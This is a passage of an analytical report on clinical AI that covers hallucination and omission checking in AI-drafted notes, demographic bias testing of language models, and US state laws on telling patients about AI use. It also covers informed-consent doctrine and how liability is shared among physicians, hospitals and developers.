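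Pieces was right that the field has no common standard. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, could not combine their results, partly because they defined hallucination differently. Each company should therefore publish its definition beside its hallucination rate. It should also settle the definition before checking begins and have clinicians with no stake in the product apply it.

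### Checking for inventions and omissions

An invented detail in an AI-written note can look helpful. *Hardening The Shell*, by Tortus, a company that makes a note-writing tool, gives the example of a patient who takes paracetamol "when needed" and a draft note that lists the dose as 500 mg twice daily. Another doctor could then change the treatment because of a dose the patient never took.

A reviewer finds invented statements by comparing every statement in the draft with the record or recording. Finding omissions is a separate task, in which the reviewer first lists the facts the note should contain and then looks for each one in the draft.

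A pilot at Stanford shows why both are necessary. For ten weeks in 2025, a tool called MedAgentBrief drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays for 11 doctors on one unit. In their feedback on 100 drafts, the doctors reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). A vendor with these results could truthfully advertise a 2% hallucination rate for a tool that left something out of one draft in four. Many of the missing facts concerned events after the tool wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

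Doctors' notes have errors too, so a fair evaluation compares AI-written notes with them. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs without knowing who had written which. They found the AI versions similarly correct, more concise and less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the doctors'. By contrast, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* found that blinded raters scored the AI versions of one-line summaries higher for accuracy and completeness.

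An evaluator should also test how a tool handles a false statement already in its input. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting one fabricated detail in each of a set of otherwise standard cases. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a single instruction reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, so a result for the underlying model may be a poor guide to how a finished product with different instructions behaves.

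### Testing whether a patient's background changes the answer

The usual bias test for a language model keeps the clinical facts the same and changes only the description of the patient. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published a test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. Half of the cases were real and half were synthetic, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026).

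The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often advised no further testing for those with a low income. They also sent patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Extra care does not help patients who do not need it. A patient's background can sometimes justify a different plan. For example, a homeless patient may have nowhere safe to recover, but income does not change whether a head injury needs a scan.

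Omar and colleagues, from the same team, used the method to test GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case. GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Language models also change their answers when nothing about the patient has changed. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran identical cases repeatedly through six models and found that pairs of runs disagreed 2.5% to 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. Many bias tests report a "flip rate", the share of answers that change with the patient's description. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no decision, its expected value is:

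**flip rate = average disagreement between identical runs + (change in probability)²**

Suppose a label raises the chance of an intensive care recommendation from 50% to 60%. Identical runs would disagree 49% of the time on average, and runs with and without the label would disagree 50% of the time, so the flip rate would barely reveal a bias of ten percentage points. Evaluators should therefore count how many answers move in each direction. The *Nature Medicine* study compared how often each group received a recommendation, so random changes alone are unlikely to explain its consistent differences.

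### The newest bias tests

Tests published in late 2026 produced conflicting results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on six pain cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing only the name. In the main study, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The estimates for pain severity were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, and the smaller first study could not rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points.

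The models differed far more from one another. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. A vendor that replaces the model behind its product could therefore change the advice for every patient, even if neither model is biased.

Other tests did find differences by patient group. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* collected 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models changed some answers when the prompt included the patient's race or sex, but the effects were small. Claude, for example, gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis than White patients and Asian patients a slightly better one. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) found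 that demographic details left 97% of one model's triage answers unchanged but only 25% of another's.

The results do not necessarily conflict. Young and Matthews did not vary income, housing or sexual orientation, factors that produced some of the clearest effects at Mount Sinai. The models and tasks also differed, so a good result for one model on pain treatment does not show that another is fair in triage.

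These studies all tested recommendations, but a note-writing tool can be biased in its wording. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or adherence to treatment even when its answer stays the same. To test such a tool, a hospital could submit the same record under different names and compare which facts and judgments appear in the drafts. The hospital should also compare errors in real notes across groups, such as patients who speak different languages. The rule of three applies to each group separately. If a group accounts for 5% of 300,000 error-free notes, its 15,000 notes support only the claim that its error rate is below 1 in 5,000.

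### Reviewing a draft before signing it

A practitioner who signs an AI-drafted note takes responsibility for its contents. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the World Medical Association both hold physicians accountable for how they use AI, and Australia's regulator of health practitioners tells those who use AI scribes to check the records for accuracy. Medicare's conditions for hospitals legally require record entries to be complete and authenticated by the person responsible for the service. A 2025 Texas statute requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, in line with the state medical board's standards. Some laws also waive the duty to tell patients that AI wrote a message once a practitioner has read it.

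These rules give little detail on how closely doctors should read AI drafts, and there is little evidence on what doctors do in practice. epocrates reports that doctors in the Stanford pilot used AI text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges. They judged that 88 of the 100 drafts they assessed in detail had no potential for harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. That draft said the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the treatment was complete and that the tablets were preventive, for another condition. Independent reviewers saw no risk in the draft, which again suggests that severity ratings depend heavily on who makes them.

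The doctors reported no severe errors in 100 drafts, but by the rule of three, that result only supports a severe error rate below 3%. The count also leaves out any errors the doctors missed.

A low edit rate does not by itself show that doctors are reviewing AI-written notes carefully. In the 2023 Pieces announcement, a hospital's chief medical officer cited the low percentage of edits by clinicians as a sign of quality. Doctors would make few edits if the drafts were accurate, but also if they signed without reading, and experiments on over-reliance give reason to suspect that some do. A hospital could test how well its doctors review drafts by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many they catch.

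### Whether careful review cancels the time saved

Critics of drafting tools object that a doctor who checks a note properly could have written it in the same time. The Stanford pilot largely supports them if only time is counted. One of its doctors estimated that a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write. The doctors thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the savings measured from the record system's logs were about three minutes at most and were not statistically significant.

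Average burnout scores nevertheless fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale. The researchers suggest that revising a draft feels easier than starting from nothing. The pilot is weak evidence that the tool caused the change, because it included only 11 doctors and neither account mentions a comparison group. Still, the tool could plausibly make note-writing less tiring even if it saves no time. The researchers warn that this benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients, which would also take away the time needed for review.

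A doctor who has treated a patient all week can spot a wrong statement in a draft quickly, but one who has just met the patient needs longer to check it properly. One Stanford doctor found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge, which are also the cases where the doctor has the least knowledge with which to correct a draft.

Better design can speed up part of the review. MedAgentBrief linked each statement to its source note, so a doctor could check a doubtful one without searching the record. The links don't help doctors find omissions, the most common fault in the pilot, because a missing fact has no link. A hospital could have the tool display results that arrived after it wrote the draft, and require doctors to check the diagnoses, drugs, allergies and follow-up plans against the record every time. If these checks take as long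 as writing the note, the hospital should not count on the tool to save time, and it should not shorten the review to make it do so.

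## Telling patients that AI was used

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note is responsible for its contents, but the patient may never learn that software drafted it. No general federal law requires US hospitals to tell patients that AI was used in their care. Several states have passed disclosure laws, but these laws cover quite different uses of AI.

### California's notice and its exemption

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), usually called AB 3030, took effect on January 1, 2025, according to the National Law Review. It applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The communication must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays on screen throughout an online chat or video, and is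 spoken at the start and end of a phone call. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, and any communication that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

Suppose a blood test shows that a patient's potassium is slightly high. The clinic's software writes an explanation and sends it through the patient portal before anyone has read it. The message needs both the notice and the contact instructions.

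The same message needs neither if a nurse reads it in the morning and sends it, even without changing a word. A receptionist's reading would not count, because the reviewer needs a health care license or certificate. The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have someone check their messages. However, the statute does not specify how carefully the nurse has to read, and the patient cannot tell how thorough the review was.

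In a third case, software marks a suspected tumor on a CT scan and a radiologist writes the report. According to LexBlog, AB 3030 covers "synthetic" output, meaning content the system has created, rather than predictions about existing data. The patient therefore gets no notice, although the software may have influenced the diagnosis far more than it influenced the potassium message. If generative AI then wrote the patient a letter about the result and nobody reviewed the letter, the notice would cover the letter but not the reading of the scan.

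### Two Texas laws

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, covers the case California leaves out. A practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment, must tell the patient. Human review does not remove this duty, since the same law requires practitioners to review the records AI creates. The radiologist in the example must therefore disclose the software, and a nurse who acts on a sepsis alert probably must too. The statute does not specify how or when to disclose, which makes compliance difficult for radiologists, who seldom meet their patients.

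The other law, HB 149, has applied since January 1, 2026, and is now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). It requires health care providers to give notice if an AI system is used "in relation to" a service or treatment. They must give it by the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but providers can give it through a link to a web page.

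The scope of HB 149 is unclear. Providers must give the same disclosure as government agencies, that a person "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system", but a patient whose scan goes through detection software doesn't interact with it in any ordinary sense. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as limited to care in which the patient interacts with AI. *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients Related to the Use*, an analysis by the law firm AGG, describes it as covering virtually any AI system used in care. The broader reading better fits the bill's phrase "in relation to" and is safer for a hospital to follow.

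| Does the patient have to be told? | California AB 3030 | Texas SB 1188 | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI message about a test result, unreviewed | Yes | Only if a practitioner used AI for diagnosis or treatment | Probably |
| The same message after a nurse has reviewed it | No | Only if a practitioner used AI for diagnosis or treatment | Disputed |
| Scan read with AI help | No | Yes | Disputed |

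Under SB 1188 the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and a licensing board can suspend a practitioner after three violations. Penalties under HB 149 are higher, at $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, but the provider first gets 60 days to correct the problem. Patients cannot sue under HB 149.

### The state laws of 2026

By late July, 22 states had enacted 33 AI laws affecting health care in 2026, out of more than 280 bills, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). The new duties to inform patients mostly concern note-writing tools and psychotherapy.

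The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026) requires health professionals to tell patients aloud before recording any part of a visit for AI to transcribe. The bill originally required the patient's consent and would have made the clinician work without AI if the patient refused, according to AGG's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*. The final act requires only disclosure. Licensing boards can discipline a professional who breaks it, but patients can claim damages only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 649 (HB 475)* (2026).

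Rhode Island requires providers that use AI to document visits to notify patients and to review the documentation for accuracy afterward. The law's text, which Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes in full, does not specify a form of notice or a penalty.

Rules for mental health care are stricter. Maine requires therapists to get consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session, and to explain in writing how they will store the recording, whether it will be used to train other software, and when they will delete it. Colorado requires written consent for such recordings. From January 1, 2027, Arizona will require behavioral health professionals to obtain and document informed consent before any service that involves AI, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*.

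Recording is the use of AI that patients are most likely to notice without being told, because there is often a phone or microphone on the desk. Patients don't see a risk score used to decide who gets a care manager, and the new Louisiana and Rhode Island laws don't cover such scores. Colorado's general AI law might have covered them, but Manatt Health reports that the version passed in May 2026 exempts most health care providers subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

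### Whether federal action has displaced these laws

As of early December 2026, the state disclosure laws still appear to be in force. The president's December 2025 order against state AI laws cannot repeal a state statute. The Justice Department first acted under the order in April 2026, when it joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's original act. The department objected that the act's discrimination provisions would make developers consider race and sex. That objection doesn't apply to a law that only requires notice, although xAI's separate free speech claim might be adapted to challenge one.

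Congress could override the state laws and has considered doing so. A draft House bill of June 2026 would block, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, but it expressly exempts laws on using AI, which would include duties to notify patients. A Senate draft reported in September is a greater threat because it would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) shows that the dispute was still open at the end of November.

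The federal health department also declined to require notice to patients in its 2024 anti-discrimination rule, pointing out that patients can ask for the information under their HIPAA right of access, Fierce Healthcare reports. But a patient has to suspect that a tool was used before asking, and the medical record may not show it.

### Whether informed consent already requires disclosure

In states without a disclosure statute, a patient's best legal argument is based on informed consent. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose "material" facts, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding about treatment. Many states follow this standard, while others require doctors to disclose only what a reasonable doctor would. The second standard is little help to patients who weren't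 told that AI was used, because doctors do not customarily mention their software.

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found only a few situations in which existing doctrine might require a doctor to mention AI, such as when the patient asks, when the tool is unusually opaque or has an outsized role in the final decision, or when the hospital uses the tool to cut costs rather than to improve care. The law had changed little by October 2025, when the law professor Sara Gerke said in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that case law was limited and that the doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

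Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the *Canterbury* standard should reach much further. The note opens with a patient who hears from a trusted doctor that an MRI shows no tumor, and learns weeks later that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Doctors must disclose facts that a reasonable patient would consider material.
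2. Courts already treat the identity and role of the decision-maker as important to patients' autonomy, for instance when another surgeon steps in, a trainee takes part, or an outside service reads a scan.
3. AI now shares in the judgment. In radiology it sorts the queue of scans, flags abnormalities and shapes the radiologist's first impression.
4. Its part in the judgment is therefore a material fact, and doctors should disclose it once AI goes from being a background tool to a "meaningful participant".

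Rodriguez concludes that doctors must tell patients when AI was used, and calls this the Algorithmic Disclosure Rule. The rule doesn't require doctors to explain how the software works, and it doesn't give patients a right to veto its use or to have a reading done entirely by humans.

The claim that AI contributes to the judgment has good support, since the biased model in the *JAMA* experiment clearly affected what hospital clinicians concluded. The comparison with substitute surgeons is weaker. Patients often choose their surgeon and consent to that person operating, but few choose their radiologist, and software that a radiologist can overrule is more like an assistant than a replacement. The outsourced scan is a closer match, because in both cases someone or something the patient has never heard of helps read the scan.

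The proposed rule's limited scope is also in tension with the *Canterbury* standard, under which a fact is material because it bears on a decision to accept or refuse care. If the patient can't refuse the software, it is less clear which decision the disclosure informs. The best answer is that the patient can still seek a second reading elsewhere or question a surprising result, though this applies to a planned scan and not to one in an emergency department.

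A court would also have to decide when participation becomes "meaningful". Software that only moves a scan up the queue leaves the reading to the radiologist, but it can delay another patient's diagnosis by hours. A hospital could reasonably classify this as meaningful participation or not.

### Risk and what the patient can do

Mello, Char and Xu took a narrower view in *JAMA* in 2025, limited to tools with human oversight. Mello's slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, summarize their test as two questions. The hospital first asks how great the risk of physical harm is, given how likely errors are to reach patients and how serious they would be. It then asks whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, by opting out or changing their behavior in a way that helps them. Depending on the answers, the hospital asks for consent, tells the patient,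 or does neither.

The slides include a sample consent form for a note-writing tool. The other rows below are one plausible application of the test.

| Use of AI | Risk of physical harm | What the patient can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that records a visit and drafts the note | Low if the doctor corrects the draft | Decline the recording | Ask |
| Unreviewed message about a test result | Can be high, because nobody checks it first | Call the clinic before acting on it | Tell |
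| Scan read with AI help | Serious if both the tool and the radiologist miss a tumor | Ask for a second reading | Tell |
| Sepsis alert | High | Very little | Neither |

Under the framework, a hospital that tells patients it uses AI should also explain what the tool does, roughly how it works, what the clinician's role is, why the hospital thinks the tool improves care, how it monitors the tool (including in subgroups), and any choice patients have. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues also want health care organizations to be open about their use of AI in general, even when patients don't need to be notified at the bedside, and to involve patients in governing it.

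This is a better guide for hospitals than a rule based on AI's share in the judgment, because it focuses on cases where patients can use the information. But the question about patients' choices has a weakness, because the hospital decides whether they can opt out. A hospital that offers no alternative also reduces its own duty to tell them. Hospitals should consider what choice they could reasonably offer before they conclude that patients have none. A public list of the tools in use, with their purposes and test results, would cover cases such as the sepsis alert, where a very sick patient cannot act on a notice but a relative or journalist might.

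### Other tools and unread notices

Doctors have long used decision aids without mentioning them. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes examples from the *JAMA* article, including automatic electrocardiogram readers and summaries from the medical reference UpToDate. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence in Real-World Health*, a focus group study, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons would next have to ask permission for each type of suture. Physicians in the study feared that required disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to their own paperwork.

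*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* replies that AI tools differ from these aids because they are harder to explain, the evidence that they help is inconsistent, and they usually prompt an action rather than supply information. They also reach clinicians unrequested, whereas a doctor chooses to look something up. These differences are real, but some older software shares them. A simple sepsis checklist can also send unrequested alerts, and few doctors could explain how an electrocardiogram machine arrives at its reading. The reply therefore better supports disclosing the use of opaque, poorly tested tools of any kind than disclosing the use of everything called AI.

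The objection that patients don't read notices is harder to answer. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* notes that people rarely read or understand the forms they already get. A web link satisfies HB 149 but will probably reach very few patients. Louisiana's spoken notice is more likely to reach them because a person gives it when it matters.

A notice that AI was used can help after something has gone wrong, even if few people read it. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, one heart patient wanted to know about AI because "if something goes wrong, I will know who to contact".

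Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London raise a more basic objection, which the Greenwall Foundation summarizes. They argue that consent makes it acceptable to expose someone to a risk they have chosen, but cannot replace standards that make a tool safe, effective and fair. For example, mentioning AI in the admission papers does not excuse a hospital for using a bad sepsis model.

### What patients say they want

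Patients consistently say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. In surveys cited by Stanford Health Policy, 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. About 60% would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, by Briody, Singh and colleagues, reports a single-center survey in which 96% of respondents wanted to know if AI interpreted their scans. Most also wanted to give consent, 53.4% in writing and 33.6% verbally. This survey was voluntary, so people who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

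These figures are high partly because respondents give up nothing by agreeing to be told. Patients' views vary more in conversation. Two-thirds of the roughly 42 heart patients in the cardiovascular study thought it important to be told about every use of AI, but some did not care about uses such as scheduling. Patients and physicians were both divided in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. One patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools are no concern of the customer, while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

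These studies support disclosing AI use in diagnosis and treatment much more strongly than in office work. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* therefore proposes simple disclosure for low-risk tools, informed consent for high-risk ones, and a middle level called assent.

Experiments suggest that disclosure reduces trust somewhat. In two experiments published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people identical medical advice with different labels. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic if the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a doctor. In a Duke University study published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, patients slightly preferred AI-written replies to those by clinicians, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written them.

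Participants in both experiments judged hypothetical messages, and neither experiment tested what happens when patients find out later that AI was used. Mello lists arguments for disclosure, including that candor builds trust and that a lawsuit would reveal the use of AI anyway. A small loss of satisfaction is a poor reason to withhold information that most patients want, and if the tool is unreliable, patients are better off trusting it less.

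### Tools that are untested or weaker for some patients

The patient notification laws in California, Texas, Louisiana and Rhode Island don't require anyone to tell patients how well the tool works for people like them. Under HB 149, the Texas attorney general can demand a tool's performance metrics and known limitations while investigating a complaint, but the patient has no such right.

This information is much more likely to be material than the bare fact that AI was used. For example, the skin lesion classifier DeepDerm missed most cancers on dark skin. A reasonable patient with dark skin would surely want to know that before relying on a "benign" result, and could act on it by asking for an examination or a biopsy. Both the *Canterbury* standard and the two-question test therefore favor telling the patient.

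Bridges (2024), in *Race in the Machine*, argues that obstetricians and other providers have a duty to disclose, as part of informed consent, that they rely on AI that probably encodes racial inequities. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* expresses doubt that patients have an unrestricted right to choose their doctor's mental aids, but it includes uncertainty about whether a model was validated in the patient's population among the more defensible grounds for refusing it.

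The argument against disclosure is that it burdens the patients for whom the tool already works badly. They would have to weigh a warning that other patients never get, and some might avoid care. This objection is strong when the hospital knows that the tool performs worse for them. A hospital with DeepDerm's results should stop using a "benign" result to rule out further examination of patients with dark skin, and explain to them why a doctor will examine the lesion, rather than ask them to accept the risk.

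If nobody has tested the tool on a group of patients, the hospital can only say that it doesn't know whether the tool works less well for that group. It can give every patient the same notice, for example: "This software was tested mostly on light skin. A doctor will check your result, and you can ask for a second opinion." With a common notice, doctors don't have to guess anyone's race or skin type, and patients can judge for themselves whether it concerns them.

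The doctor can give such a notice only if someone has told them the facts. A vendor may never have published results by patient group, and many hospitals have not run their own tests for bias. A hospital that has not tested can still tell patients so.

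## Who is liable when clinical AI harms a patient

Disclosure and testing can reduce errors, but clinical AI will still harm some patients. In the United States, liability for that harm depends mostly on negligence and product liability law, which courts developed long before the software existed. Few judgments deal with AI directly, so physicians, hospitals and developers are all lobbying over who should pay.

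### What the American Medical Association proposes

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a liability framework for clinical AI on October 29, 2026. It gives physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the tools distinct responsibilities, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Developers and hospitals make many of the decisions about a tool, so the AMA believes doctors should not be solely responsible for protecting patients from its failures. In the framework, the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms in which one party promises to cover the other's losses from a claim, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

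Two weeks later, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, organizations that require the use of a specific product would be responsible for the resulting errors. One of the AMA's examples is a system that makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to verify.

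Nashville Medical News' *AMA Advances New Principles to Put AI into Practice* quotes an earlier AMA position that whoever mandates the use of AI must be assigned "all applicable liability", and that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failures. The AMA has also criticized the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose 2024 policy holds physicians accountable for outcomes. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that liability should be shared and fall on whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, was surprised by how much the federation's policy emphasized physicians.

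The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals would protect them. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, does not want the FDA to impose monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. But Ehrenfeld told TechNation that many companies also oppose placing all liability on the user. They have a commercial reason, since a doctor who bears all the liability may refuse to use the product.

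Two US Senate bills introduced in 2025 take opposite approaches to developer liability. The RISE Act would give developers immunity when a professional such as a doctor uses their product, provided they publish a model card and certain design specifications. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that injured people could sue developers for defects. The American Association for Justice, the trade group for patients' lawyers, has long opposed limits on malpractice suits. Its members also have reason to object to the AMA's shield, because it would remove an insured defendant and leave the patient to sue a company that may have better defenses.

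### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove four things: that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person in that role would, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury did real harm. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, whose conduct is compared with that of a reasonably competent member of the same profession.

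Product liability concerns the product rather than the conduct of the person using it. A product can be defective because the maker produced it incorrectly, designed it badly or failed to warn of a danger. In principle the patient does not have to show that the maker was careless, but many US states require the patient to show that a safer design was feasible, and a warning claim usually depends on what the maker knew or should have known.

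In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses software that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The developer tested it almost entirely on light skin, and the instructions give only an overall sensitivity of 90%. A Black patient shows the doctor a dark patch on the sole of one foot. The software classifies it as benign, and the doctor does not refer the patient. Eight months later a specialist diagnoses a melanoma that has spread.

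The doctor's duty is clear, but breach may be hard to prove. If most competent doctors would have trusted an FDA-cleared tool with a stated sensitivity of 90%, this doctor acted reasonably. The patient has a stronger case if the patch would have worried a competent doctor who had no software. Kusterbeck gives a similar example from emergency medicine, in which a tool might mark a patient with early sepsis as safe to discharge although an experienced physician can see that something is wrong. A doctor who suppresses that judgment because of a score has a weak defense.

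KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece by a former medical examiner, argues that real review requires the records, enough time to compare them and the authority to decide. A doctor who gets only a finished score lacks these but still has a reviewer's legal exposure. The vendor's disclaimer can make the doctor's position worse, because the doctor has agreed in writing that the judgment was theirs alone.

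A clinic is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for instance by choosing a poor tool or failing to test it. Fewer than half of US hospitals with predictive models had tested them locally for bias in 2023, so a clinic that skipped this testing can argue that it followed common practice. Courts do not always accept this defense, because a whole industry can be careless.

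A clinic that tests the software, finds a performance gap and does nothing faces greater legal risk than one that never tested, because its own report proves that it knew. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to discourage testing. The incentive would be weaker if courts also treated the failure to run a feasible test as negligence.

A hospital can also risk liability by removing an older safeguard. In a teaching case by Mello, a hospital introduces an AI tool that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the risk of sepsis is 25% or higher. Nurses had previously screened every patient at the start of the shift with a simpler calculator and their own observation. If the hospital stops the old screening and the tool misses a patient whom a nurse would have noticed, the patient can argue that dropping the check was negligent, even if the new tool is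 more accurate on average.

The developer could have prevented the error more easily than any other defendant, but it also has the most legal defenses. To argue that the design was defective, the patient could cite the Diverse Dermatology Images research, in which further training on diverse images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. This suggests that a safer design was feasible. The patient could also argue that the warnings were inadequate, because the instructions omitted that the developer had hardly tested the tool on dark skin.

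The developer may rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a medical product must warn the doctor rather than the patient. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) says the doctrine may protect AI developers where clinicians evaluate and apply the recommendations. It should not help this developer, which did not warn the doctor about the limited testing. If the instructions had disclosed it, the developer's defense would be much stronger and the doctor's much weaker. Disclosure can therefore shift liability to a doctor who cannot fix the tool.

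### FDA authorization as a defense

Federal law can block state lawsuits over a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval, its most demanding review, bars state claims that would impose requirements different from the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had held that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't bar such claims, because the FDA only compares the device with an earlier one. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k), so their developers usually cannot use this defense.

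The De Novo route is less settled. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) discusses *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a federal court in Louisiana accepted De Novo authorization of a glucose monitor as a basis for blocking a patient's claims. If other courts agree, a review that may never have included a subgroup evaluation could give developers of new types of AI device strong protection against lawsuits. Patients could still sue a developer for breaching a state duty that matches a federal one. For example, the FDA's rule for cancer-detection software in radiology requires enough test cases from important cohorts, and a patient could argue that the developer had not followed it.

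Gerke et al. (2025) write in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* that current AI transcription tools used to write notes, by contrast, do not count as regulated devices, so others have to ensure that they are safe. Their developers cannot cite FDA authorization as a defense, but a patient who sues also has no FDA review to use as evidence.

### Proving that the gap caused the harm

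Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that several parties contribute to an AI-assisted decision, and that an opaque tool makes it difficult to show whether bias in the model caused an injury. In the melanoma case, the patient has to prove at least that the lack of testing and training on dark skin led to the wrong result, that the result changed what the doctor did, and that an earlier referral would probably have prevented the harm. If the doctor testifies that they would not have referred the patient whatever the tool's result, the second link fails.

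Subgroup results can help with the first link. Every tool misses some cancers, so the developer can say that this patient's might have been one of them whatever the skin tone. Suppose the tool misses a share *m₁* of cancers in the better-served group and a larger share *m₂* in the patient's group. If a properly developed tool would have missed only *m₁* in both, the share of misses in the patient's group that come from the gap is:

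**(m₂ − m₁) / m₂**

Civil courts generally ask whether a cause is more likely than not, that is, above 50% probable. The formula exceeds 50% only if *m₂* is more than twice *m₁*. Some US courts have applied the same reasoning to drugs and chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

| Tool | Missed in the better-served group | Missed in the patient's group | Share of misses due to the gap |
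|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sepsis alert from the first section | 12.5% | 50% | 75% |
| DeepDerm, the skin lesion classifier | 31% | 77% | 60% |
| Invented tool with sensitivities of 90% and 82% | 10% | 18% | 44% |

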